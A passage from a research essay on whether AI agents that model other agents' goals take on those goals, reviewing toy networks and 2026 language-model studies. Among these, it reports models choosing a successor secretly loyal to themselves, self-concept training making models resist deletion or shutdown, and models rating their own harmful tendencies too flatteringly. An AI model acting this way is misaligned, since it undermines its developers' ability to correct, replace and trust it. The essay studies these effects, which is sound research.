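Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that he had expected a different argument for empathy. In that argument, other people are the most important part of a person's surroundings and among the hardest to predict. Everyone has a brain that is extremely good at running a human mind, so it is efficient to use that brain to predict them. Running somebody else's thoughts then activates some of the machinery behind one's own feelings and goals, which produces similar feelings.

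This is a better argument for spillover than any based on reward models, because it says the same machinery handles the other person's goals and one's own. Byrnes answered that he had never doubted that such simulations occur or are useful, but he doubted that they motivate anyone to help. If imagining Ahmed's pain is unpleasant, that unpleasantness still has to persist when one remembers that the pain is Ahmed's in order to motivate help. Another commenter added that people sometimes deal with such discomfort by not thinking about how the other person feels, which has few consequences for them if that person has no power over them.

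Another commenter described suddenly turning around a strategy game against a slightly stronger opponent, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling. When an opponent is trying hard but outmatched, the commenter feels a little sorry for them, which is probably not what the opponent feels either. The commenter concluded that people react to the feelings they simulate, and that a more accurate simulation would not make their reaction match those feelings.

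These examples are good evidence against automatic copying of feelings, but weaker evidence about preferences. A player who laughs at her opponent's dismay might still like risky attacks slightly more after an evening of predicting him, and she would have no feeling from which to notice the change.

### Wanting Frank's beer

One commenter on Millidge's essay argued that spillover would have different results from sympathy. In the commenter's example, an agent that models someone who likes chocolate will probably pick up the thought "chocolate is good for me too" rather than "it is good for me when he eats chocolate". The two would then come into conflict when there isn't enough chocolate for both.

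The commenter also suggested how the leak might happen. An agent with limited data and computing power will model everyone else's beliefs by starting with its own and adding corrections. But to predict people, it must also model what they value, and the commenter speculated that it might come to use the same general model, with corrections, for its own values. Much of this sharing does no harm, because some goals, such as getting money, are useful to almost anyone as a means to something else. But the agent may have trouble distinguishing these goals from the things people want for their own sake, and take on some of both.

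On Yudkowsky's view, a maximiser with a separate model of each person would not take on any of their motives. It could model a torturer in complete detail without coming to want to torture, or a saint without becoming any kinder. An agent that mixed its own states with those it modelled could be changed by modelling either one.

The mechanism Millidge describes works in the opposite direction from spillover, because the agent applies its own values to other people's situations. An agent that likes chocolate would be pleased to see Frank eating some even if Frank hated it. As long as the reward model learns only from the agent's own rewards, Frank's preferences can't affect it. But if the agent also learned to predict Frank's choices with the same weights, his preferences could alter the agent's. A developer who encouraged shared weights in the hope of producing sympathy might then get spillover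 as well. For example, an AI that had to predict fraudsters' behaviour to catch them might acquire some of their greed.

Byrnes's argument about correction applies to spillover too, but only where the agent tries out the motive it has picked up. If it caught Frank's taste for beer, it would have a beer, get no reward and lose the taste. An aversion would be harder to lose, because an agent that caught somebody's dislike of ambiguous gambles would turn them down and never find out that they paid well. Some bad motives do bring rewards. If an agent picked up a willingness to deceive and the deception worked, it would get no error signal to correct the motive.

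### Two designs from 2018

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) draws on simulation theory, citing Gordon and Goldman, to build an agent that infers another player's goal. The agent chooses its moves with a network that takes in the state of the game, its own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal. To predict the other player's move, it runs the same network with the two goals swapped and the state described from the other player's side. It then compares the predicted move with the real one and adjusts its estimate of the goal until the prediction fits better.

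In one game, two players each had a secret colour. Both gained from collecting coins in either player's colour and lost from collecting coins in a third. The self-modelling agent collected significantly more coins in its partner's colour than in the third colour, while agents that did not estimate the partner's goal collected as many of one as of the other. In another game, two players competed for scarce ingredients, and only one could finish its recipe. The self-modelling agent won about 75 to 80 per cent of the time against rivals with other designs. Across the games, its final estimate of the other player's goal was correct in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

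The recipe game is a clear case of simulation without sympathy, since the agent ran its rival's goal through its own decision-making to beat that rival. Spillover was also unlikely, because the design quarantined the other player's goal very effectively. That goal was only an input, which the agent estimated afresh in each game, and the weights changed only in response to the agent's own rewards. But the agent's own goal was also an input, and it changed from one episode to the next, so the agent had few lasting preferences that another player's could affect.

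Raileanu and colleagues also built two other agents for comparison, and these come closer to a test of spillover. One used a single network, with shared weights trained on both tasks, to choose its own moves and predict the other player's next move. The other used a separate network for prediction. Both predicted the other player's moves correctly about half the time. The researchers compared the agents' scores but did not check whether the first agent's own choices had become more like its partner's, though this would have been easy to do.

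Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) took the other approach in *Machine Theory of Mind* and built the ToMnet, a network that only observes other agents. One part summarises an agent's past behaviour, another summarises the agent's apparent mental state in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. The ToMnet learned to predict the movements of many kinds of agent on a grid. It also passed a version of the Maxi test, predicting that an agent would go back to an object's old location if the object had moved while the agent could not see it.

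The ToMnet can predict behaviour without being able to carry it out. It learns what agents in general are like and then what the particular agent it is observing is like, which is close to how theory-theorists believe children learn about minds. It has no goals or rewards of its own that a simulated motive could change. Rabinowitz and colleagues called placing such a network inside an acting agent an important next step, and also raised the possibility that agents might use their own experience to understand others. A ToMnet inside an agent would be as safe from spillover as one outside it only if it shared no weights with the rest of the agent that both predicting and acting could change.

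### Later systems

Many later designs keep the model of the other agent separate, and some make it explicit enough for a person to read. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, have a language model read a description of a situation and write a small program that represents the surroundings and a rational agent in them. A second component then works backwards from what the agent did:

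probability of a goal given the actions ∝ prior probability of the goal × probability of the actions given that goal

If a student walks past one food truck to look for another, the system raises its estimate of how much she wants the other truck's food. Its answers matched human judgements more closely than those of larger models that reasoned in words, including OpenAI's o3. The program represents the student's desire as a number, and calculating that number does not train the language model that wrote the program.

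*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) gives the language model a larger role. A robot helping a person build something has to infer what the person is trying to make. For each possible target, the language model generates the actions a person would plausibly take and compares them with what the person actually did. This would be close to simulation if the robot chose its own actions with the same model, but a model whose weights stay fixed throughout the task couldn't acquire a lasting new preference from it.

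*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a network much like the ToMnet to help an agent act, a step Rabinowitz and colleagues had hoped for. In the cooking game Overcooked, the network estimates the probability that a partner has each of several intentions, such as picking up an onion. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) makes the contents of such a model more visible. Its network observes simulated pedestrians and represents what each one wants separately from which of 24 places each believes to be open. A researcher can edit either and see how the predicted destination changes. Such a record would make it easier to check whose desire the system is representing.

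*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) continues the work on self-modelling. It describes agents that learn a model of their own rewards and apply it to what they see happening to others, in effect estimating what they would have earned in the other's place. The agents learned to cooperate in three games in which selfish learners usually fail, including one where some agent has to clean a river, without reward, so that apples will grow for everyone.

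The cooperation came from a social preference that the designers added, not from the estimates. Using the same estimates, one version rewards an agent when others do well, and another penalises it for falling behind them. The design also protects the agent's tastes, because the reward model learns only from the agent's own experience. But this also causes an egocentric error whenever tastes differ. An agent that likes apples will estimate that another agent is doing well when it gets apples, whether or not the other agent likes them.

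### A worked example with shared weights

A network with three weights can show when sharing leads to spillover. Suppose an agent's own value for an option is w + s, and its estimate of the option's value to Frank is w + u. The weight w is shared, while s affects only the agent's own value and u affects only its estimate for Frank. All three weights start at 0, and the option's true value to Frank is 4.

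Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If the agent trains only on Frank's choices, w and u affect the error equally, so they rise by equal steps until each reaches 2 and they add up to 4. The agent now predicts Frank correctly, but the value it places on the option for itself has also risen from 0 to 2, without the option having become any better for it.

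Now suppose the agent trains at the same time on its own choices, for which the correct value is 0. Errors about Frank push w and u up, while errors about itself push w and s down. Since w receives both pushes, it always equals s + u. The only values that also make w + s = 0 and w + u = 4 are w = 4/3, s = −4/3 and u = 8/3. The agent shares as much as before, but its private weight s now cancels the effect of w on its own value.

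| Training | w | s | u | Own value | Estimate for Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frank's choices only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Frank's choices, then its own | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Both at the same time | 4/3 | −4/3 | 8/3 | 0 | 4 |

Even when the agent trains on both, its own value rises from 0 to about 0.77 with small steps before falling back. This is the temporary spillover that Byrnes expects, and an agent that stopped training too early would keep some of it. In the third row, the agent learns about Frank first and itself afterwards. Its own value recovers, but the shared weight now causes an egocentric error: the agent's estimate for Frank slips from 4 to 3, towards its own value.

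The effect also depends on how many people the agent models and how much they agree. Suppose it learns about nine people who all value the option at 4, with a private weight for each person, and never trains on its own choices. The errors for all nine push w up, and the agent's own value reaches 3.6. If half the people valued the option at 4 and half at −4, w would stay at 0. An agent that modelled a whole population would therefore tend to pick up what most of its members wanted, good or bad, rather than any one person's peculiarities.

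Sharing therefore makes spillover possible but not certain. Designers can prevent it by giving the model of other people its own weights, or by stopping errors in predicting other people from changing the shared weights, as Raileanu and colleagues did. They can also keep training the agent's own choices, but this corrects only the values that the training reaches. If an agent learned to predict millions of people and was then trained on a limited range of its own choices, other people's motives would be most likely to show up in situations outside that range.

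## Evidence from language models that represent themselves and others

Large language models come close to this case. A developer first trains a network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people want and do, and then uses far less data to train it to reply as an AI assistant. The network uses the same weights to continue a novel about Frank and to answer a user's question.

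The assistant is itself a character that the network has learned to produce, so its "own" preferences are just the ones the network shows when replying as the assistant. This makes it an odd test case for simulation theory, which starts from a person who has preferences before she models anyone else's. But researchers can read a network's internal activity, alter it, and retrain the network on any text they like, which they can't do with a person.

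### Reading and training

A language model can process text about Frank during a conversation or during training. When a user describes Frank and asks what he will choose, the model's weights stay fixed. Its representation of Frank exists only in its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes from the conversation's text, so any effect on the assistant's own choices ends with the conversation. Training on text about Frank changes the weights, and this affects later conversations that never mention him. Only training could therefore make premise 5 true of a language model. These temporary and lasting effects are hard to separate in a person like Clara, whose brain keeps learning while she thinks about Frank.

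Even without further training, a model can mistake another's motive for its own. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) gave two copies of the same model private cards about choosing a delivery service. Each card assigned its reader a priority, such as fastest delivery for one copy and highest reliability for the other. Xu then let one copy read the other's *key-value cache*, the internal record a model keeps of text it has processed, as if it were part of its own. When asked which priority it had been assigned, this copy gave its partner's in about 49 per cent of answers, both in Qwen3-4B and in Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so without access to its partner's cache. Choosing between the two priorities at random would have been about as accurate, even though the partner's card included the partner's name.

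This resembles Clara's error when she loses the tag marking an impatient impulse as Frank's. The models' error depended heavily on how the information arrived. When the partner sent a signed text message instead, the receiving model never gave the partner's priority as its own. When Xu placed the partner's cache in front of the receiver's text instead of on top of it, the error fell to 5 per cent in Qwen but only to 43 per cent in Llama. In Qwen, the error also nearly disappeared when Xu closed the link before asking the question, as one would expect if it depends on what the model is reading.

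Unsigned messages had a different effect. Both models reported in about 42 per cent of answers that they were now using the partner's priority, though they rarely reported having been assigned it. This is closer to spillover, because the model adopted the partner's motive but could still identify its original one. But the message also contained the partner's reflections on its decision, which may simply have been persuasive. Xu recorded the priorities the models reported but did not measure which deliveries they then chose. The receiving copy also did not have to infer what its partner wanted, because the card stated it.

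### Emotions taken from stories

The best evidence that a language model reuses its representations of other minds when it replies as the assistant comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, a direction in which the activations move when the emotion is present.

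The researchers then asked the assistant to choose between 64 activities, presented in every possible pair, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Finally, they added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Under the standard Elo formula, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an equally rated one would now win about 77 per cent with the blissful vector and 15 per cent with the hostile one.

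Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 vectors. They first measured how strongly each emotion's natural activation correlated with the assistant's preferences, then added the vectors. Emotions that correlated with liking an activity also made the assistant like it more when added, and the two measures agreed closely across the 35 vectors (r = 0.85). So vectors from stories about invented characters can change what the assistant says it prefers.

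This is good evidence of reuse, but it is not a case of leakage, because the researchers added the vectors themselves. They did not test whether writing a story about a hostile man makes the assistant like an activity less afterwards. They also added the vectors to the words that described the activities, which may have made an activity seem more or less pleasant without changing what the assistant looks for in one. Similarly, Clara's k could stay at 0.01 while someone persuaded her that the £20 was really £12.

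### Whose emotion it is

Sofroniew and colleagues studied how the model keeps the user's anger apart from the assistant's, using dialogues between a human and an assistant in which they set each speaker's emotion independently. For each emotion they extracted four vectors: the human's emotion during the human's turn and during the assistant's turn, and the assistant's emotion during each of those turns.

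The vector for the human's emotion during the human's turn was very similar to the one for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The two vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking were also very similar to each other. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles, so activity along one gives almost no information about activity along the other. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers Person 1 and Person 2.

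The model therefore has two separate codes, one for the present speaker and one for the other party. The user and the assistant swap codes as they take turns, so neither code belongs to the assistant. While the assistant is replying, its anger and the user's are in different codes, which is a kind of quarantine. When the user speaks next, the user's anger is represented in the code just used for the assistant's. The coding is therefore not fully agent-independent. It is the same whoever is speaking, but it differs between speaker and listener.

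The vectors from the stories were closer to the representation of the present speaker, so the assistant, while replying, is represented more like a story character than like the user. If modelling another's motives does change the model's own, playing or narrating a character may be riskier than answering someone. On Fisher's account of actors, we would expect the same of people.

The representation of the other speaker's emotion also seemed to partly encode how the present speaker might react to it, which would lead the model to respond to the user's emotion rather than copy it. The researchers wrote eight conversations in which a fitting reply would differ in tone from the user's message. The emotions active at the end of the message correlated only weakly with those active at the start of the reply (r = 0.11). The "loving" vector rose at the start of the reply in all eight, including when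 the user complained of a useless answer. The researchers did not find a lasting emotional state for the assistant or any other character. The model seems to retrieve a character's emotion from the earlier text when it is relevant, so there may be no lasting mood that another person's mood could change.

### A preference code that several characters use

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied preferences directly, rather than emotions, in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly asked each model which of two tasks it would do, and scored thousands of tasks by how often it chose them. They then trained a *probe*, a simple formula, to predict the scores from the model's activations. Finally, they told the model to play other characters and applied the same probe, trained only on the assistant's choices,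 to those characters.

An evil character provided an informative test because its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (r = −0.146). A probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should therefore have got the evil character's the wrong way round, but its readings correlated positively with them (r = 0.243). The probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model played the assistant, and the reverse when it played the evil character. Gilg and colleagues could also control which of two tasks Gemma chose by adding the probe's direction to one and subtracting it from the other. Across six characters, this moved the chance of Gemma choosing a given task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent.

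This is the closest evidence yet for an agent-independent value code in a language model. Roughly the same direction represents "worth doing" across characters, while the character determines which tasks qualify. But a correlation of 0.243 leaves most of the evil character's preferences unexplained, and each probe was biased towards the character whose choices it was trained on. In Qwen, the probe did not transfer at all between the assistant and a version of the model that further training had made sadistic, and adding the direction did not control choices as it had in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma, the smaller model, may have had to fit its characters' preferences into a shared space, which would be consistent with Wyrick's results with tiny networks.

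The model was also playing the evil character rather than predicting what such a character would do. As with Frank's beer, a shared scale doesn't by itself change anyone's valuation.

### Keeping a character's beliefs apart from the facts

Researchers know more about how models separate other people's beliefs from what the models treat as true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) describes two findings from 2024. Zhu and colleagues used probes to read a character's belief from a model's activations, and could steer that belief by altering those activations. Bortoletto and colleagues found that models represent the facts in their earliest layers but a character's belief only in intermediate ones.

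Steele and colleagues worked out how part of this separation works. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. To find where a model stored the colour, they copied small parts of its activity from one example into another and checked whether the answer changed. They found a "slot" that held a colour but did not mark whether it was Anna's belief or the fact. A change fitted to control answers about Anna's belief was 89 to 95 per cent as effective at controlling answers about reality. A different part of the activity, which they call a router, selected which of the two colours the question was about.

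A mind that used tags to keep other people's simulated states separate from its own might store them this way, with the contents in a common format and a separate router tracking whose they are. If the router failed, the model would answer a question about the cup with Anna's colour. Whether models handle desires in the same way is unknown, since the experiments concerned the colours and materials of objects.

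The router may also not be specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B stories like Maxi's, in which something moves while a character isn't looking. They also gave it stories about a photograph that had gone out of date, and short pieces of code in which a copied list keeps its old contents after the original changes. Largely the same components of the network detected the mismatch in all three. When the researchers added the signal for an out-of-date photograph to a story about a character who had seen everything, it pushed the model towards the answer that would fit a false belief, at least as well as the signal from other belief stories did.

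On this evidence, a model can pass Maxi's test without simulating Maxi or having much of a theory about minds, because it only has to detect that a record is out of date. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has further machinery specific to beliefs. They also cite a 2025 study by Sclar and colleagues in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9 per cent on stories selected to be difficult, so passing the standard version had not shown a general ability. The debate between simulation theory and theory-theory may not apply to networks as neatly as was assumed in the last section's worked example.

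### Training on somebody else's thoughts

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of lasting spillover. The researchers studied what a model learns from examples of how a character talks. They wrote sets of about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set, then asked every copy kinds of questions that the training had not covered, such as why something had happened or what the speaker would do. For each question, the copy chose from six replies, one for each belief.

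The comparison relevant to spillover is between four ways of presenting the same training sentences: as the model's own replies in a conversation, as another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ..."), as entries in the model's own thought record, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table gives the percentage-point increase in how often the model chose the trained belief when it answered about itself.

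| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Learning Sam's reactions therefore changed the models' answers about themselves at least three-quarters as much as learning to give those reactions as their own. The toy network with a shared weight behaved the same way when it trained only on Frank's choices, with no training on its own choices to correct it.

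The models distinguished Sam from themselves to some extent. Those that had learned Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam more than their judgements about themselves, and those that had learned the reactions as their own replies did the reverse. But the difference was only a few points, and judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training, changed by similar amounts. The models seem to have learned mostly how a person reacts, and only a little about which person reacts that way. Garvert's participants showed something similar when their estimates of one partner moved towards another's.

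It is doubtful that mindreading caused the change. The worksheet examples were not the thoughts of anyone the model was following, yet they had two-thirds to three-quarters of the effect of Sam's thoughts. The model's own thought record, written in the first person, also had a smaller effect than Sam's thoughts. If it mattered most whose thoughts they were, the thought record should have had the second-largest effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect is largest when the model produces the reactions as its own replies, and that grammatical person is not what matters.

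A language model also learns to predict Sam by learning to produce his thoughts word for word. Clara can predict that Frank will take the £15 without saying "I'll take the £15" herself, but the model's correct prediction is itself a sentence, such as "I always get this wrong", that it could equally output as the assistant. Its simulation is therefore hardly off-line, and in this respect the model is more like an actor at rehearsal than a person guessing what a friend will do.

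Above all, these are beliefs about the self, not goals, so a model that describes itself as incapable has not acquired anything that Sam wanted. Such beliefs can still affect behaviour. Models trained on their own "incapable" replies were about three to six times as likely as those trained on "capable" ones to choose "I don't know" for factual questions that both had answered correctly. They also gave up more often when told they had got something wrong. But Wu and colleagues ran these tests on models that had learned the reactions as their own. It remains untested whether Sam's thoughts would have had the same effects, or whether the model would have adopted Sam's wishes.

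When Wu and colleagues put a belief in the prompt instead of training the models, the most effective prompts moved the models' answers by 6.7 to 21.4 points. Prompting can thus have nearly as large an effect as training, for as long as the prompt is there.

### Changes that any training would cause

A model trained on Sam's thoughts can change simply because it was trained, whatever those thoughts were. In the same study, training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events made the three models in the table 14 to 24 points more likely to describe themselves as worthy. A researcher who trained a model only on a confident Sam and found a similar rise might have wrongly attributed all of it to Sam's thoughts. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they average over all six beliefs. A model that picks one belief more often must pick the others less often, so the changes from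 neutral training add up to zero.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found such changes across a much wider range of behaviour. They raised 24 traits, such as power-seeking, cooperation and narcissism, one at a time by prompting or training, and measured how the others changed. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some of this movement depended on the target. For instance, training a model to be more cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Another part, which they call *drift*, was the same whichever trait they trained. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, drift led back towards its version from before it was trained as an assistant.

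An experiment on spillover would have to subtract drift:

effect of learning about Frank = total change − change after equivalent training on something else

Suppose one copy of a model learns to predict an impatient Frank and another learns to predict a patient one. Afterwards, the first copy chooses to take the money immediately 8 percentage points more often than before, and the second 2 points more often. If the two Franks influence the model equally but in opposite directions, drift raised both figures by 5 points, the impatient Frank added 3, and the patient Frank subtracted 3. An experimenter who trained only the first copy would have reported an effect of 8 points, and one who trained only the second would have concluded that a patient Frank makes the model less patient. The two influences may not be equal, since Thomas and colleagues found that patient partners influenced people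 more than impulsive ones did. A third copy trained on comparable text about neither Frank would show whether they are.

### Learning about one's own kind

Other experiments have trained models on text about other agents and changed what the models choose, not just how they describe themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on the same general text with different amounts of writing about AI. They tested the models on dilemmas in which an AI assistant could, for example, build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one secretly loyal to its own. A model trained on ordinary text chose, 45 per cent of the time, the option that the researchers counted as misaligned. Adding millions of documents about AI systems that behave well, about 1 per cent of the training text, reduced this to 9 per cent, while adding documents about AI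 systems that behave badly raised it to 51 per cent.

The benefit of the good examples extended to dilemmas the documents had not covered, but the harm from the bad ones did not. The benefit also lasted after all the models had gone through the same training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples still chose badly in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

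These results support premises 5 and 6 less strongly than they would if the documents had been about somebody else, because the documents were about AI systems and the test began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. A model that had learned that "AI assistants don't deceive their developers" could apply this to itself without any simulation. The documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, so the model may have learned the reasons along with the behaviour, which in a person would count as Fisher's export.

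Changing what a model says it is can be enough to change its choices. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained copies of five models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the process now running. They filtered out any statement that expressed a preference, an intention or a value. Copies that identified with their weights became 45 points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and copies that identified with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject ending it. In most cases, their resistance to losing other things fell. The copies had not been given a desire to survive, and there was no other agent whose desire they could have adopted.

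Meyer and colleagues could only suggest that a changed self-description might change people's behaviour, but it evidently can change a language model's. An experiment that found a model adopting Frank's choices would therefore have to rule out that the model had merely come to represent itself as the same sort of agent as Frank.

### What models know about themselves

A model's own report of whether its preferences had changed would be weak evidence. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well 12 models could predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of situation, such as giving in to a user who wrongly disputes a correct answer. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did (r = 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. A model's behaviour correlated more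 strongly with its answers about how "capable AI agents in general" would behave (0.28) and with what the other models had said about themselves (0.35).

The large models from leading companies were no better at identifying their own tendencies. The only consistent effect of the word "you" was to make the models' answers more flattering. They put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

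Language models seem to predict themselves using a theory of AI assistants and little else, as we would expect if theory-theory were true of their self-knowledge. Gopnik argued that people likewise work out their own desires with the theory they use for everyone else. It doesn't follow from the models' self-predictions that they also use a theory to predict other agents or to make choices. On some tests, such as which school subjects are hard, models behave so alike that each has little distinctive to know about itself. On others they differed a great deal and still predicted themselves poorly, though in the longest tasks they had seen only the opening.

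Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own past behaviour. The training improved their predictions of that behaviour but also changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Learning to predict an agent did change the model's choices, but because that agent was the model itself, the result does not show whether learning to predict another agent would do the same.

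### An experiment that would settle more

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to predict a different agent's goals and then measured, controlling for drift, whether the model's own choices moved towards those goals. Such an experiment could adapt the method in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), in which researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between gambles according to a risk preference they had specified, then tested it on choices it had not seen. The new experiment could use the same kind of test but train the model only to predict another agent's choices.

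The model would first make several hundred choices between smaller sums now and larger sums later, and the experimenter would use these to estimate its discount rate, k. It would then learn to predict Frank's choices from third-person sentences, such as "Frank waited for the £20", so that it was never trained to state Frank's choices as the assistant's own. Afterwards it would choose for itself again, in new conversations that didn't mention Frank and used sums and wording that weren't in the training. The experimenter would compare several versions of the training to separate the possible causes of any shift in k.

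| What the model learns to predict | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| An impatient Frank, or a patient one | How much of the change is drift |
| The same answers as the output of a sorting rule | Whether practice with the answers is enough |
| A Frank whom the text describes as foolish with money | Whether the model treats his choices as good advice |
| Frank's choices mixed with the model's own earlier ones | Whether training on its own choices prevents the shift |

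The sorting-rule version serves as Garvert's control, and the foolish-Frank version adds a comparison that nobody made with human participants. The experimenter should also ask the model to predict a stranger's choices. If those predictions moved as far as the model's own choices, it would have learned that people in general are impatient, as Wu's models seem to have learned about Jordan. The experimenter could give a separate group the same facts about Frank in a prompt, without any training. The effect of those facts should vanish in a new conversation, and if it persisted, the measurement would be faulty. Each version would need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could easily exceed a shift of 3 points.

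The last step is to try to undo the part of training that moved the model's own k. This is impossible with people, but an experimenter can see how training changed each of a model's weights. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they removed the component of the training that was specific to one belief, and the model's preference for that belief weakened. If the model could still predict Frank well after the experimenter restored its patience, its patience and its predictions would depend on different weights, and the shift would have been a by-product of training that a developer could remove. If restoring its patience always made its predictions of Frank worse, the model would be using the same weights to represent his impatience and its own.
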